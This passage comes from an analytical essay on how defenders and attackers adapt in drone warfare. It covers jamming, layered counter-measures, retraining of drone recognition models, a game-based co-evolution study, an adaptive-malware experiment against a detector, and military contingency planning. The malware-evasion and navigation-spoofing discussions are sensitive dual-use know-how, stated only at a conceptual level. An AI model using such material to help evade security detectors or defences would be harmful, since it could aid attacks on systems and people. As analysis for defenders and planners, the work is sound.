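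The company also doesn't say how many emitters, attempts or failures there were, and it has a product to sell. The flight still went further than the simulated test of February 2026, after which L3Harris had promised a live flight with real emitters in an earlier announcement (2026).

Rerouting can weaken a defence even without learning. Russian flight paths changed to avoid Secret's jammer after his unit set it up. With a system like this, the first few aircraft to meet a jammer could divert the rest of the same attack, and the defender would lose most of the surprise of a new position.

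### Retraining between missions

Much of the learning happens on the ground, where people can collect recordings and retrain a model before the next flight. Kasapoğlu describes Ukraine's battlefield data as unparalleled and ready for its Western allies to use in training autonomous weapons and AI-driven battle networks. This data has an advantage over staged images because it shows real Russian equipment in combat. But it shows the Russian army only as it was on the day of the recording. An ally's model trained on old footage could fail against new camouflage, as Ukraine's did in 2022, and would probably do even worse against a different army.

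Scaleout, a Swedish company founded by Uppsala University researchers, wants to make such repairs faster. NATO selected it for the alliance's innovation accelerator in February 2025. In Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025), Scaleout's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, warns that without updates, machine-learning systems may lose their relevance when they are needed most.

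Scaleout uses federated learning, in which several computers train a shared model without pooling their raw data. *Une startup soutenue par l'OTAN développe des modèles d'IA légers*, on the French site Developpez, describes how this could work in the field. Drones and pilots' tablets send selected updates to a computer at a platoon or company headquarters whenever they have a link. That computer retrains the model on new data from several sources and sends the improved version back. Hellander gives the example of a model trained in a desert that performs badly in a city. He hopes to release several versions during one operation, or even in one day.

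Small drones typically run a finished model in flight, while retraining happens on a ground station or a more capable computer, Hellander says in TechRadar's *‘Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity’*. The software selects images likely to improve the model, such as unfamiliar objects, and a person labels them. Technicians fine-tune the model and test it against a benchmark. They can also run the new version alongside the old one before an operator approves it. Some news reports give the impression that the drones themselves learn as they fly. RBC-Ukraine, a news agency, writes that the algorithms can continue learning during an operation.

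#### The June 2026 demonstration

In a demonstration for the Swedish Air Force, Scaleout tested whether this process can continue after a station loses its connection. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* summarises the company's account of 30 June 2026. The demonstration used two ground stations connected to control software in the cloud. The station at an air base kept a stable link, while the link to the other, in a laboratory in Uppsala, deteriorated and then failed. The Uppsala station continued to analyse images at full speed and to carry out active learning. After reconnecting, it sent its stored data in order of priority: a signal that it was working, critical alerts, signs that the model was becoming less accurate, model updates and routine measurements.

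RBC-Ukraine, relaying a report by Ars Technica, says instead that field units continued training after they lost contact with the central laboratory. The software might behave the same way in both cases. But a link is easier to lose at a laboratory than at a forward base, where the station might also lose power or the people who label its images.

It is also unclear how much the disconnected station learned. Active learning mainly means selecting useful images for a person to label, so the station could have done this without improving its model. But the stored data included model updates, and Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI* (2026) claims that a station can label images, train a model and deploy it with no outside connection. The accounts give no detection rates from before and after the disconnection.

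Another Scaleout demonstration, in early 2026, showed that a drone can be highly autonomous without learning. A drone from the arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors searched an area, ranked the vehicles it found and attacked an armoured engineering vehicle in less than 320 seconds, without needing a radio link. People had set its priorities in advance. According to Tom's Hardware, these demonstrations came before any NATO order or use in combat.

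### A simulated contest between two learners

In war, both sides change at once, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed to the outcome. A simulation can keep one side fixed. Hill (2025), in *Co-Evolving Complexity*, trained an attacker and a team of four defenders against each other in a simple computer game.

The game is played on a grid 10 lanes wide and 30 squares deep. The attacker creates units that advance towards the defenders, and chooses traits such as speed, health and damage. Stronger units require disproportionately more energy, so the attacker has to balance the strength of its units against their number. The defenders move sideways, shoot, heal and use special abilities. The attacker wins when one of its units reaches the defenders' edge or when any defender dies, so the defenders can only try to last as long as possible.

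Both sides learned by trial and error over 500 games, and Hill repeated the training 100 times. In separate runs, only one side learned while the other acted at random.

| Attacker | Defenders | Average length of game (steps) | Games with flanking | Games with spreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 19 | 10.3% | 0.8% |
| Random | Trained | 216 | – | 13.2% |
| Trained | Random | 14 | 13.7% | – |
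| Trained | Trained | 83 | 94.0% | 92.6% |

Flanking means creating threats on opposite sides of the board, and spreading means moving the defenders apart to cover them. In the same pattern, trained attackers learned to put a tough unit in front of a more damaging one, and trained defenders learned to concentrate their fire on one lane. Hill had not programmed any of these tactics.

Trained defenders lasted 216 steps against a random attacker but only 83 against a trained one, a drop of more than 60 per cent.

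Hill concludes that when one side stopped adapting, the other side's strategic development quickly stalled. The experiment does not quite show this, because the random opponents had never adapted. The defenders also improved against the random attacker, from 19 steps to 216. They rarely coordinated, but they may not have needed to. A closer test would let both sides learn, then freeze one and keep training the other.

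The result gives defenders no reason to stop adapting. The attacker that trained against random defenders developed few tactics, but it won in 14 steps on average.

Hill also reports that the defenders' survival time rose and fell as the attacker found new tactics and the defenders learned to counter them. The evidence for this is weaker, because the published curve illustrates the general pattern and does not show data from a training run. Hill suggests that the attacker may switch between flanking and shielding as the defenders learn to counter each one. By the end of training, though, it was using each tactic in well over 90 per cent of games, so at least 92 per cent of games must have included both. It therefore seems more likely that the attacker added tactics than that it kept abandoning them.

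The training was short and ran on an ordinary laptop, so longer training might produce a different pattern. The simulation also made learning unusually easy for the attacker, which could see the whole board, including the defenders' health and energy, and received an accurate score after every game.

### Malware that adapts to its detector

*Whetstones*, a technical report (Luo, September 2026), comes closer to a real contest. Luo set adaptive malware against a new detector on an isolated network of virtual computers. Malware is software that acts on a computer against its owner's wishes, in this case by exploring the machine, staying on it and copying data out.

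The malware learned its behaviour during training, and its model did not change after deployment, but it could still respond to the defence. It slowed down when it detected more defensive activity, and after repeated alerts it could replace itself with a version that looked different. In a test on 31 July 2026, it completed its tasks while four existing security products, including Microsoft Defender, ran on the same machine and detected nothing.

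Luo's detector learns which combinations of events are normal on a computer and looks for departures from them. It caught the malware 93 per cent of the time, with a false-positive rate of 3.84 per cent. Harmless programs vastly outnumber malware, and if that false-positive rate applied to every program checked and one program in 1,000 was malicious, about 41 of every 42 alarms would be false. Luo found that regular activity by ordinary system software could resemble the malware, and added an identity check that runs before the defence can kill a program.

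The 93 per cent figure applies to the original malware. Luo then produced variants of it and tested them over four generations:

- A blacklist, which blocks only known threats, raised no alerts in any of 12 combinations of variant and defence level. It killed nothing, so it gave no variant an advantage over the others.
- When the new detector hunted the malware and killed what it found, none of nine variants survived.
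- In the next generation, more irregular timing made the malware die faster, because a fixed limit in its design prevented it from varying its timing enough.
- In the fourth generation, after two of the fixed settings became adjustable, one variant survived all three of its runs. It completed its tasks and went undetected in six patrol rounds.

The detector did not keep its 93 per cent once the malware changed further. The surviving variant used more irregular timing and kept its files in a location that was not hidden, two changes that Luo had predicted from an analysis of the detector. Luo's identity check looked for programs running from hidden, deleted or temporary locations. This rule protected harmless software, but it may also have protected the variant.

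Three runs are very few. Even if the variant's true chance of surviving a run were only 37 per cent, it would survive all three about one time in 20. Six patrols at 90-second intervals cover only about nine minutes. One researcher, Luo, built the malware, the detector and the laboratory, but registered the experiments in advance and published negative results.

The experiment shows how variants of a program can escape a detector over several generations, but it does not show malware redesigning itself in the field. Researchers ran the selection in a laboratory and recorded how long each variant survived and which tasks it completed. A real attacker would rarely have such complete information about failed variants.

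### Feedback that misleads

Wrong information can be worse for a learning system than missing information. Luo's malware sometimes treated unrelated activity on the computer as a sign of detection and transformed itself unnecessarily. A defender can cause similar mistakes deliberately, for example with a decoy that burns like a real target.

Suppose an attacker's software compares two ways of approaching a target. Let s be the true hit rate and f the share of misses that the software records as hits. The recorded success rate is

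s + (1 − s) × f.

The low approach hits 20 per cent of the time, but it leads many drones to decoys, so half of its misses look like hits. The high approach hits 40 per cent of the time, and only a tenth of its misses look like hits.

| Approach | True hit rate | Misses recorded as hits | Recorded hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| High | 40% | 10% | 46% |

The software will choose the low approach, which is half as good. More flights will only increase its confidence in the wrong answer.

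The decoys reverse the ranking because they affect one approach more than the other. If half the misses on both approaches looked like hits, the recorded rates would be 60 and 70 per cent, and the high approach would still rank higher. But the difference would be half as large, so the attacker would need roughly four times as many flights to detect it.

Sharing updates can spread such errors. If one station trains on footage of decoys and passes on its update, other drones may repeat the mistake without having seen a decoy. An opponent who gained access to a station could also insert a harmful update directly. Hellander told TechRadar that updates in a federated system have to be secured, validated and audited. The attacker can also check the results independently, for instance by comparing the drones' reports with the next day's satellite images, but the delay gives up some of the speed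 gained from automatic learning.

### Testing a weapon that keeps changing

An army has to know that a weapon is still safe after its software changes. In the United States, the main rules are in Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The January 2023 text requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt and use counter-measures. It does not prohibit machine learning, but a weapon that has passed its initial operational test needs further testing after any change. Testers must confirm that the change has not weakened critical safety features, and must find and test any new operating states, meaning new ways the system can behave.

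Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. These weapons need a new review if changes to the algorithms, the targets or the expected counter-measures fundamentally alter the approved use, so an opponent's adaptation could force one. Weapons that attack only targets selected by a person generally do not need this approval, but the testing rules still apply to them.

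These rules fit retraining between missions fairly well, since technicians can test each new version before they send it out. The benchmark, trial alongside the old model and operator's approval that Hellander describes could be part of that process. Technicians cannot run such tests when a drone rewrites its own software in flight, so the directive probably limits learning in flight to choices that testers have covered beforehand, such as switching among approved frequencies. Hellander also warns that uncontrolled retraining during a mission creates serious problems of assurance.

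Testing for rare errors takes many trials. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an error occurs less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 attempts without an error. A computer can quickly run 3,000 recorded images through a recognition model, but 3,000 test flights for every update would be impractical. Most testing will therefore probably use recorded images, even though they cannot show how the opponent will respond to the new version.

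Keeping a person in control avoids some of this work. Kasapoğlu describes how Ukrainian operators on shore steered naval drones by satellite link throughout an attack. The operators could respond to changing conditions themselves, and the drones entered combat sooner than Ukraine could have developed and certified a fully autonomous system. But the drones depended on a link that an opponent could try to jam.

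## How to defend against an opponent that adapts

A defender who only replaces each jammer after it fails will spend much of the war without a working one. A defender can slow or limit the opponent's recovery by using several counter-measures at once, choosing ones that are hard to escape, keeping one in reserve, hiding how well they work, or attacking the operators and factories behind the weapon. Each method has drawbacks, and an opponent can find ways around all of them.

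### Using several counter-measures at once

In the wave example, 109 of 1,000 drones got past a single jammer in the first attack. Suppose the defender adds a gun. One per cent of the drones are immune to it, perhaps because they fly too high, and it also stops 90 per cent of the rest. If immunity to the jammer is unrelated to immunity to the gun, a drone has a 10.9 per cent chance of getting past each and a 1.2 per cent chance of getting past both, so about 12 drones get through. On average, only 0.1 of the 1,000 drones are immune to both, so nine times out of ten there are none.

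In that case, copying the survivors helps the attacker much less than before. The number of drones that get through rises from 12 to 25, 70 and 96 over the next three waves, then levels off at 100. Against the jammer alone, 919 got through in the fourth wave. The attacker ends up with drones that are immune to either the jammer or the gun, but the other measure still stops 90 per cent of them.

An engineer can put both features on one drone instead of copying an existing one. But it is harder to discover which features work when two counter-measures operate together. Against the jammer alone, an immune radio raises a drone's chance of getting through from 10 to 100 per cent, so a handful of flights will reveal the benefit. With the gun firing as well, the same radio raises the chance from about 1 to 10 per cent, and the attacker needs roughly 100 flights with each radio for an 80 per cent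 chance of detecting the difference. A defender who adds the gun only after the jammer fails lets the attacker solve each problem separately, which takes fewer flights.

#### One change that defeats both

The calculation holds only if a drone's immunity to the jammer is independent of its immunity to the gun. Suppose instead that the gun crew finds drones by detecting their radio signals, and that one drone in 100 is controlled through a fibre-optic cable. The cable drone transmits no radio signal, so neither the jammer nor the gun can stop it. About 20 drones get through in the first wave, and half of them have cables. In the next two waves, 507 and 990 get through. A single jammer that is 99 per cent effective would give the same results, so over several waves the two measures do worse than one 90 per cent jammer.

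Pettyjohn and Campbell (2025), in *Countering the Swarm*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), note that radio receivers of this kind do not work against pre-programmed drones such as the Shahed either. The defences that Sutea lists against fibre-optic drones, such as physical barriers, radar tripwires and acoustic sensors, depend on the drone's body or its noise. Devices that all depend on a radio signal can fail together, so a defender checking that its defences are independent should ask whether each one depends on a radio signal, a sound, a visible shape or something solid to hit.

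Defences can also fail together because of something they share on the defender's side. If the jammer and the gun both rely on one radar that misses 5 per cent of drones, about 60 in 1,000 get through even when none is immune, compared with 10 if detection were perfect. A large attack can also overwhelm every layer at once. Ukraine lost its first Patriot air-defence system when 75 Gerans attacked it one after another and the defenders shot down 73, according to *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine’s Air Defences* (2025), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think-tank.

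#### Keeping the old layers

War on the Rocks describes how Ukraine's air defence combines tools that differ in cost and in the altitudes and areas they cover. Together they give wide coverage, but a drone may still meet only one of them. Once Russia's Geran drones were flying above the machine guns' range, at up to 13,000 feet, Ukraine turned to interceptor drones and reduced the number of machine-gun teams. The guns had been keeping the drones high even when they hit nothing. RUSI reports that after the reduction, Russia went back to flying low, where interceptors have trouble picking out a drone against the ground.

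The teams would have been expensive to maintain because they took up some 50,000 people. The army at the front has the same difficulty. Watling and Bronk (2024), in *Protecting the Force from Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, note that a platoon carrying both jammers and anti-drone weapons must either grow or accept more expensive and complicated vehicles. They would give every platoon detectors and jammers, and put dedicated guns and interceptors with the battalion. Pettyjohn and Campbell also want more handheld and vehicle-mounted defences for small units. All four authors accept that soldiers will shoot at drones, but Watling and Bronk call relying on this "a terrible strategy", because the chance of a hit is low and soldiers have other work to do.

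Giving up variety also has drawbacks. Watling (2025) argues in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* that Ukraine simplified Russia's problem when shortages made it increasingly dependent on drones. Ukraine has kept more variety in air defence, and Breaking Defense (2026) reported in August that a dense, layered network of cheap short-range weapons could stop most Geran drones.

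### Targeting what is expensive to change

A firmware update can change a drone's radio frequency, but the drone will always have a body, propellers and electronics. Watling and Bronk observe that the costly features that protect a drone from jamming do not necessarily make it harder to shoot down. Jamming and gunfire therefore work well together. Jamming forces the attacker to buy fewer, more expensive drones, so the guns have fewer targets and are less likely to be overwhelmed.

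A counter-measure that lasts can stop more drones over time than one that starts out stronger. If the defender always needs 12 weeks to reply, a jammer that stops 90 per cent of drones but lasts only six weeks averages 30 per cent by the cycle-time formula. A defence that stops 60 per cent and takes the opponent 26 weeks to answer averages 41 per cent.

But the attacker may not need to change the drone. Watling and Bronk cite an industry estimate that a modern 40 mm cannon reaches an altitude of about 3,500 metres. Russia's Orlan-10 scout drone can cruise at 16,000 feet, or about 4,900 metres. No one can cheaply make an Orlan bulletproof, but its pilot can fly it above the gun's reach. A defence's value therefore depends on the cost of the attacker's cheapest way around it, which may be a different route or altitude.

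Smoke is harder for drones to adapt to, because a drone that attacks by camera has to see its target, whether a pilot or software is steering it. Watling and Bronk expect smoke to remain effective even against future drones that select their own targets, and some smoke compounds also block thermal cameras. But a unit has to release the smoke in time, so it needs a warning system with few false alarms.

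Pettyjohn and Campbell consider high-power microwaves, pulses of energy that damage a drone's electronics, the most promising defence. A microwave weapon can disable many small drones at once, however they are guided. Its range is only a few kilometres, so if it fails there may be no time to try anything else. It can also damage friendly equipment. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect China to harden at least some of its drones against microwaves. Hardening would probably make the drones heavier and more expensive, which would still help the defender somewhat. They also warn that missiles that home in on transmissions could destroy the microwave weapon.

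#### The disagreement over lasers

CSIS's *Drone Saturation*, from May 2025, recommends that Ukraine test and field high-energy lasers against Shaheds. It lists several systems of 10 to 60 kilowatts that companies already make. Four months later, Pettyjohn and Campbell wrote that such lasers did not seem mature enough to field at scale. A laser has to hold its beam on one drone before moving to the next, it needs a lot of power and cooling, and dust and humidity weaken the beam.

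The two positions are closer than they look. CSIS wants lasers in Ukraine partly because their makers need combat tests, and it gives no kill rates. A trial in one city would be a reasonable way to settle the question, and if it failed, it would cost far less than a national programme. Pettyjohn and Campbell think weaker lasers that dazzle a drone's camera could be useful sooner. According to Watling and Bronk, these can be small and fairly cheap, but the effect lasts only while the beam is on the camera, unless it does permanent damage.

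### Holding a counter-measure back

A reserve counter-measure is a defence that its owner has developed and stocked but not used, so that the opponent cannot prepare a response. Each week it stays in storage, drones that it might have stopped get through. The owner has to decide when a situation is serious enough to justify revealing it.

The political scientist Axelrod (1979), in *The rational timing of surprise*, modelled this decision mathematically. His examples were resources such as cracked codes, double agents and new weapons, which risk being exposed when they are used to surprise an opponent. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to attackers who know of a secret flaw in a target's computers. The same reasoning applies to a defender with a secret jammer.

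#### The model

Axelrod and Iliev describe a resource by two probabilities:

- Stealth (S) is the chance that the resource will still work in the next period if its owner uses it now.
- Persistence (P) is the chance that it will still work in the next period if its owner does not use it now.

The owner knows how much is at stake today but not what will be at stake later, only how likely each level is. The best policy is to choose a threshold T and use the resource whenever the stakes reach it. A low threshold means frequent use for small gains, while a high one saves the resource for important occasions that may come too late. The value of the resource is

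V = p × G / (1 − wP + p × w × (P − S)).

Here p is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given period, and G is the average gain when they do. The factor w discounts future gains, so when w is 0.9, a gain next year counts for 90 per cent of the same gain today.

Suppose a resource has an 80% chance of lasting another year if it isn't used (a persistence of 0.8) and a 40% chance if it is (a stealth of 0.4). Each year, the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6.

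| Use it when the stakes are at least | Chance of this in a given year | Average gain from a use | Value of the resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.5 | 5.47 |
| 2 | 83% | 4.0 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 67% | 4.5 | 5.77 |
| 4 | 50% | 5.0 | 5.43 |
| 5 | 33% | 5.5 | 4.58 |
| 6 | 17% | 6.0 | 2.94 |

The best threshold is 3, and in this case waiting too long is much worse than acting too soon. Using the resource every year, however little is at stake, loses only about 5 per cent of its value, but waiting for a 6 loses nearly half.

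The formula also implies that using the resource on a particular day is worthwhile if the stakes exceed w × (P − S) × V, the future value that the owner puts at risk by using it. Here that value is 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 2.1, so stakes of 2 are slightly too low and stakes of 3 are high enough.

The owner should be more patient when persistence is high, stealth is low, and the stakes are occasionally very high. If the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead of 1 to 6, the best threshold is 8, and the owner uses the resource in half of all years instead of two-thirds. If persistence is only 0.3 and stealth 0.15, the owner should use the resource immediately.

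#### Applying it to counter-measures

A secret jammer has low stealth because the opponent sees its drones fall, and that favours waiting to use it. But its persistence may also be low, since drones change for reasons unrelated to the secret. If Ukraine had built a new jammer in early 2024 and stored it unused, the jammer would have lost part of its value by the end of the year, when fibre-optic drones appeared in front of Shutyi's brigade. A stored defence will usually stay useful longer if it targets something expensive to change rather than a frequency.

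Axelrod and Iliev give China's 2010 halt in exports of rare earths, minerals used in electronics, as an example of using a resource too early. China, which controlled 97 per cent of world exports, cut off supplies to Japan during a dispute over a detained fishing captain, and Japan released him within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere. China could probably have kept its power over supply for years if it had not used it, and Axelrod and Iliev doubt that the captain's release was worth the loss.

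The model leaves out much that matters in a war, including the opponent's choices. Its results also depend on estimates of stealth and persistence that nobody can make precisely. The owner of a capability may also misjudge when to use it. Axelrod warned in 1979 that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent when the stakes are large.

Secrecy also makes a counter-measure harder to test. Pettyjohn and Campbell criticise American tests of new anti-drone systems for using unrealistic copies of enemy drones, which creates false confidence. A reserve that soldiers have never used against the real threat may create the same false confidence. The contingency plan should set out how large a stock to keep and who may release it.

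An opponent can also hold back attacks until more is at stake. Axelrod and Iliev point out that it is therefore a mistake to judge one's vulnerability by the attacks seen when the stakes are low.

#### Concealing or revealing

Showing a weapon can have political value. In *Conceal or Reveal*, an article from the winter of 2019–20 on long peacetime rivalries, Green and Long argue that a rival will not be deterred by military strength it cannot see. But if a state reveals a secret capability, its rival may find a way to counter it. Green and Long find that states are more likely to reveal a capability when it can potentially be duplicated and when they doubt that the rival can respond.

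A state can also choose how much to reveal about its capabilities. Mahnken's CSBA study *Selective Disclosure* discusses what to reveal, how and when, using cases such as the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft. For example, an army might demonstrate that it can stop a drone without showing which weakness it exploits.

For a defender against drones, the second of Green and Long's conditions probably matters most. If an opponent needs only new firmware to counter a jammer, revealing the jammer does little to deter them and may make it useless. A well-protected factory or a dense belt of guns loses less of its effectiveness when revealed. Disclosure can also help others copy the technology, a risk that Green and Long debated with two critics in *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020).

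### Hiding or falsifying the results

An opponent can fix a failure only after noticing it. The failure is obvious when jamming makes a drone drop out of the sky. A subtler defence might let the drone keep flying but make it less useful, which is harder to notice.

Watling and Bronk describe several ways to interfere with drones covertly. False navigation signals can introduce a small error into a scout drone's calculated position, so that it reports the wrong coordinates and the enemy's missiles miss. The enemy may look for a fault in the missile before suspecting the drone. False signals can also make a drone overestimate its altitude, so that it flies into the ground and the loss looks like an accident. With the right encryption keys, a specialist can alter the video that the operator sees. Defenders get these keys from captured drones or through enemy carelessness, so they can use them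 when they have them but cannot plan on getting them.

Concealment kept Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, undetected for 17 months, but it also limited the damage. Axelrod and Iliev recount how the worm sped up centrifuges in short bursts, which damaged them without destroying them outright, while the control panel showed nothing unusual. It disabled about 1,000 of 5,000 centrifuges and probably delayed the programme by only about six months.

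The cycle-time formula shows when this trade is worthwhile. Suppose hiding the results doubles the time the opponent needs to counter a measure from 6 to 12 weeks, and the defender then needs 12 weeks to respond. A hidden measure that stops 60 per cent of drones then does as well over the whole cycle as an obvious one that stops 90 per cent.

Withholding information is easier than falsifying it. If the attacker films its hits with a second drone, shooting that drone down protects the next target and leaves the attacker unsure whether its last change worked. Watling and Bronk recommend rotating transmission among several jammers to protect them from attack. This also gives the opponent less time to locate each one.

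Both armies voluntarily reveal a good deal of information that can help the enemy. For example, the interception videos helped Russia improve its scout drones. Ukraine's General Staff publishes separate interception rates for jet-powered drones and ordinary Shaheds, which may help Russia decide which to build, if it believes the figures. Governments have reasons to publish, since the public and foreign donors want to know whether the defences work. Secrecy can also slow the defender's own learning, because a brigade that hides its results from the enemy may also hide them from other brigades.

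Decoys make the opponent learn the wrong things, as in the earlier example of the two approach routes. Ukraine uses large numbers of wooden ones. But Pettyjohn and Campbell note that as sensors improve, decoys also need to imitate the heat, radar and radio signals of real equipment, which makes them more expensive and therefore scarcer. An opponent can also learn to recognise decoys.

### Attacking the source

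None of the methods described so far reduces the number of drones the opponent can build. CSIS found that Russia's weekly Shahed launches rose from about 130 before September 2024 to a peak of about 1,100 within six months. Hits on their targets reached about 110 a week, nearly ten times the previous year's average. Hits therefore grew roughly in line with launches, and Ukraine's defence stopped nearly as large a share as before. Halving the number of launches would have prevented as many hits as raising the share stopped from 90 to 95 per cent.

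CSIS recommends striking the factories, stores and launch sites, and argues that "The best place to destroy a Shahed is on the ground." It also suggests cyber operations to slow production. RUSI likewise concludes that Europe would need munitions to hit production in a war with Russia. *Countering the Swarm* does not conflict with this advice, because its recommendations are about protecting American forces from drones already on their way.

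Launch sites are the easiest part of the system to replace. CSIS lists 1,100 recorded launches from seven areas. The largest site, Primorsko-Akhtarsk on the Sea of Azov, accounted for 312, or 28 per cent. Even if Ukraine had closed it permanently, Russia could have moved the launches elsewhere. Factories take longer to rebuild, but they are farther away and often better defended. Striking them requires long-range weapons that are also needed for other targets. An opponent may respond by spreading production over many small workshops.

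Defenders can also try to restrict the supply of components. Ukraine's military intelligence has identified 200 Chinese-made parts in Russian weapons, including computers used in several types of drone and the Shahed's jam-resistant antennas. CSIS proposes sanctions, investigations and asset freezes, though it acknowledges that these would only make the parts more expensive, not cut off the supply. CSIS argues for both strikes and sanctions, but its brief does not measure how much either has achieved.

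Watling explains that Russia hunts Ukrainian drone pilots to push them away from the front as well as to kill them. If a drone has a range of 15 kilometres and its pilot works 5 kilometres behind the front, it can reach 10 kilometres into enemy territory. Forcing the pilot back another 5 kilometres halves that reach, whether the drone is guided by radio, cable or software. Russian infantry help by infiltrating between Ukrainian positions, because Ukrainian pilots have to search for them and may reveal themselves in doing so. Watling finds this approach increasingly effective, but says Russia often fails to exploit the resulting openings because it gives its infantry so little support.

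Attacks on data are less well documented. Deleting an opponent's flight recordings or recognition models could delay retraining, but data is easy to copy, so the delay would probably be short unless the opponent had no backup.

Attacking the source of a threat fails completely when the source is out of reach, as Soviet missile factories were during the Vietnam War. When it succeeds, it can make the opponent's later adaptations matter less, as happened with Germany's U-boats after the summer of 1943.

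### Comparing these methods with a faster reply

The most direct response to an opponent that adapts is to respond faster. The table compares this with the five methods. It starts from a single jammer that stops 90 per cent of drones. The opponent takes six weeks to adapt to the jammer, and the defender takes 12 weeks to respond. The effect of each method is invented, so the table illustrates how the methods work but cannot be used to rank them.

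| Change | Drones that get through, out of 1,000 that would have been sent |
|---|---|
| No change | 700 |
| Hidden results double the opponent's time to 12 weeks | 550 |
| Second measure of the same kind, failing at unrelated times | 490 |
| Defender replies in 3 weeks | 400 |
| Measure takes the opponent 26 weeks to answer | 384 |
| Attacks on the source halve the number sent | 350 |
| Reserve is ready one week after each failure | 229 |

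Holding a counter-measure in reserve works best here, but only if the defender has a new one ready each time the opponent adapts. In practice, this is a way to reply faster by doing the development work in advance. The defender can also combine it with the other methods. If attacks on the source halve the number of drones and the defender also replies in three weeks, 200 get through.

A faster reply loses its advantage if the opponent speeds up equally. If the opponent halves its time to three weeks and the defender halves its time to six, the jammer still works for a third of the time and 700 drones still get through. Both sides may be speeding up in this way. An Australian Army Research Centre paper covering the war from 2024 to mid-2026 finds that uncrewed systems have accelerated the cycles of adaptation. Fast replies also cost money and leave less time for testing.

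Legal and bureaucratic problems may delay a new defence as much as engineering does. Work on the British–Ukrainian Octopus, an interceptor drone, began after intelligence in early 2024 that Russia would launch far more Gerans the following year. According to RUSI, the designers tested and refined it that summer and autumn. It was technically ready for mass production at the beginning of 2025, and factories had capacity from February. Legal and bureaucratic problems over intellectual property within the Ukrainian government then delayed production until the autumn, after a summer of severe attacks. The delay lasted about as long as the testing.

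## What this means for military contingency planning

The Octopus interceptor was ready for production months before the Ukrainian government resolved who owned the design. A contingency plan is a good place to settle such questions, because staff officers write it before the crisis, when they still have time to decide what to do if a defence stops working.

### What a contingency plan contains

A contingency plan sets out what a military will do if a particular danger arises, such as an attack on an ally. American commands write these plans in case a natural disaster strikes or their everyday activities fail to prevent aggression or major instability, according to The Lightning Press' *Joint Planning*, an extract from a commercial guide to US doctrine. A campaign plan covers the everyday activities, and NDU Press (2017), the publisher of the US National Defense University, describes contingency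 plans as branches of it. Contingency plans should give leaders several options, including ways to de-escalate and return to the campaign.

The governing document is Joint Publication 5-0, *Joint Planning*. Its current edition dates from 1 July 2025, as Air Command and Staff College's *Joint Campaigning JC5520 Syllabus* (2026) shows. Officers on that US Air Force course analyse the mission, develop possible courses of action, test them in a wargame, compare them and turn the chosen one into orders. Four long-standing terms matter most here:

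- An assumption is something planners accept as true without proof, because they cannot continue planning without it. "The jammers will stop most of the drones" is an example.
- A phase is a stage of the operation with its own purpose, such as moving forces into the region.
- A branch is a prepared alternative, for use if events depart from the plan in a way the planners foresaw.
- A sequel is what the force does after the current phase ends in success, failure or stalemate.

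NDU Press adds that the everyday campaign should reduce uncertainty by addressing the assumptions in the contingency plan. For a drone defence, this could mean finding out in peacetime whether the likely opponent is buying fibre-optic cable.

### Treating the first week as typical

A hypothetical air base expects 100 small drones a week for 26 weeks. Its jammers stop 90 per cent of the radio-controlled ones. At the start, one drone in 100 is controlled through a cable. The opponent sees which drones get through and builds more of that type, so the ratio of cable drones to radio drones triples every week.

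| Week | Cable drones, out of 100 | Drones that get past the jammers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 3 | 13 |
| 3 | 8 | 18 |
| 4 | 21 | 29 |
| 5 | 45 | 51 |
| 6 | 71 | 74 |

A planner who assumes the jammers will stop 90 per cent of drones throughout the operation will expect about 260 to get through. If the defender does nothing else, about 2,200 will. If the planner stocks repair materials for 260 hits, they could run out in the seventh week.

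Planners can make this mistake even though they know that opponents adapt. Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, a RAND chapter written for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, describes several habits that could lead to it. One is "uncertainty absorption", a concept from the economist Herbert Simon. People low in an organisation know how weak a piece of evidence is, but their doubts get lost when they pass up a summary. A jamming crew may know that its 90 per cent success rate comes from stopping 36 of 40 drones, all of one type and in one week, while headquarters sees only the percentage. Even for that type in that week, 36 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 77 to 96 per cent.

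Early success makes overconfidence worse. Japanese officials coined the term "victory disease" for their war staffs' state of mind after Japan's first victories in the Second World War. Popper applies the term to American planning too, including the advance to the Yalu River in Korea in 1950. A team that likes its plan reads ambiguous evidence as encouraging, and a member who raises doubts late risks angering colleagues who are short of time.

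Official scenarios can also keep an old assumption in use. The Pentagon has used agreed scenarios, called integrated security constructs, to decide which forces it needs. Popper explains that the armed services negotiate these scenarios at length and are then reluctant to change them, because a new condition might weaken the case for one service's programmes. If the agreed scenario includes only radio-controlled drones, the forces planned from it may have too few defences against anything else.

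### Finding the assumption that could fail

RAND researchers led by James Dewar developed a method for this problem, called assumption-based planning, for the US Army. They published it in 1993, and Dewar expanded it in a book in 2002. The planner starts from an existing plan and works through five steps:

1. List the assumptions, including those that nobody wrote down, and pick out the "load-bearing" ones, whose failure would force a major change in the plan.
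2. Work out which of these are vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event could make them fail during the period the plan covers.
3. Define signposts, observable events that would show an assumption is failing.
4. Choose shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

The first two steps keep the work manageable. A base plan may contain dozens of assumptions, but only those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable need signposts. This rules out the assumption that the runway is long enough, which is hardly vulnerable, and the assumption that the canteen will get fresh food, which is not load-bearing. The method depends heavily on people noticing what they take for granted, and a staff that has never seen a cable drone may not realise that "drones can be jammed" is an assumption.

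### An air base defended mainly by jamming

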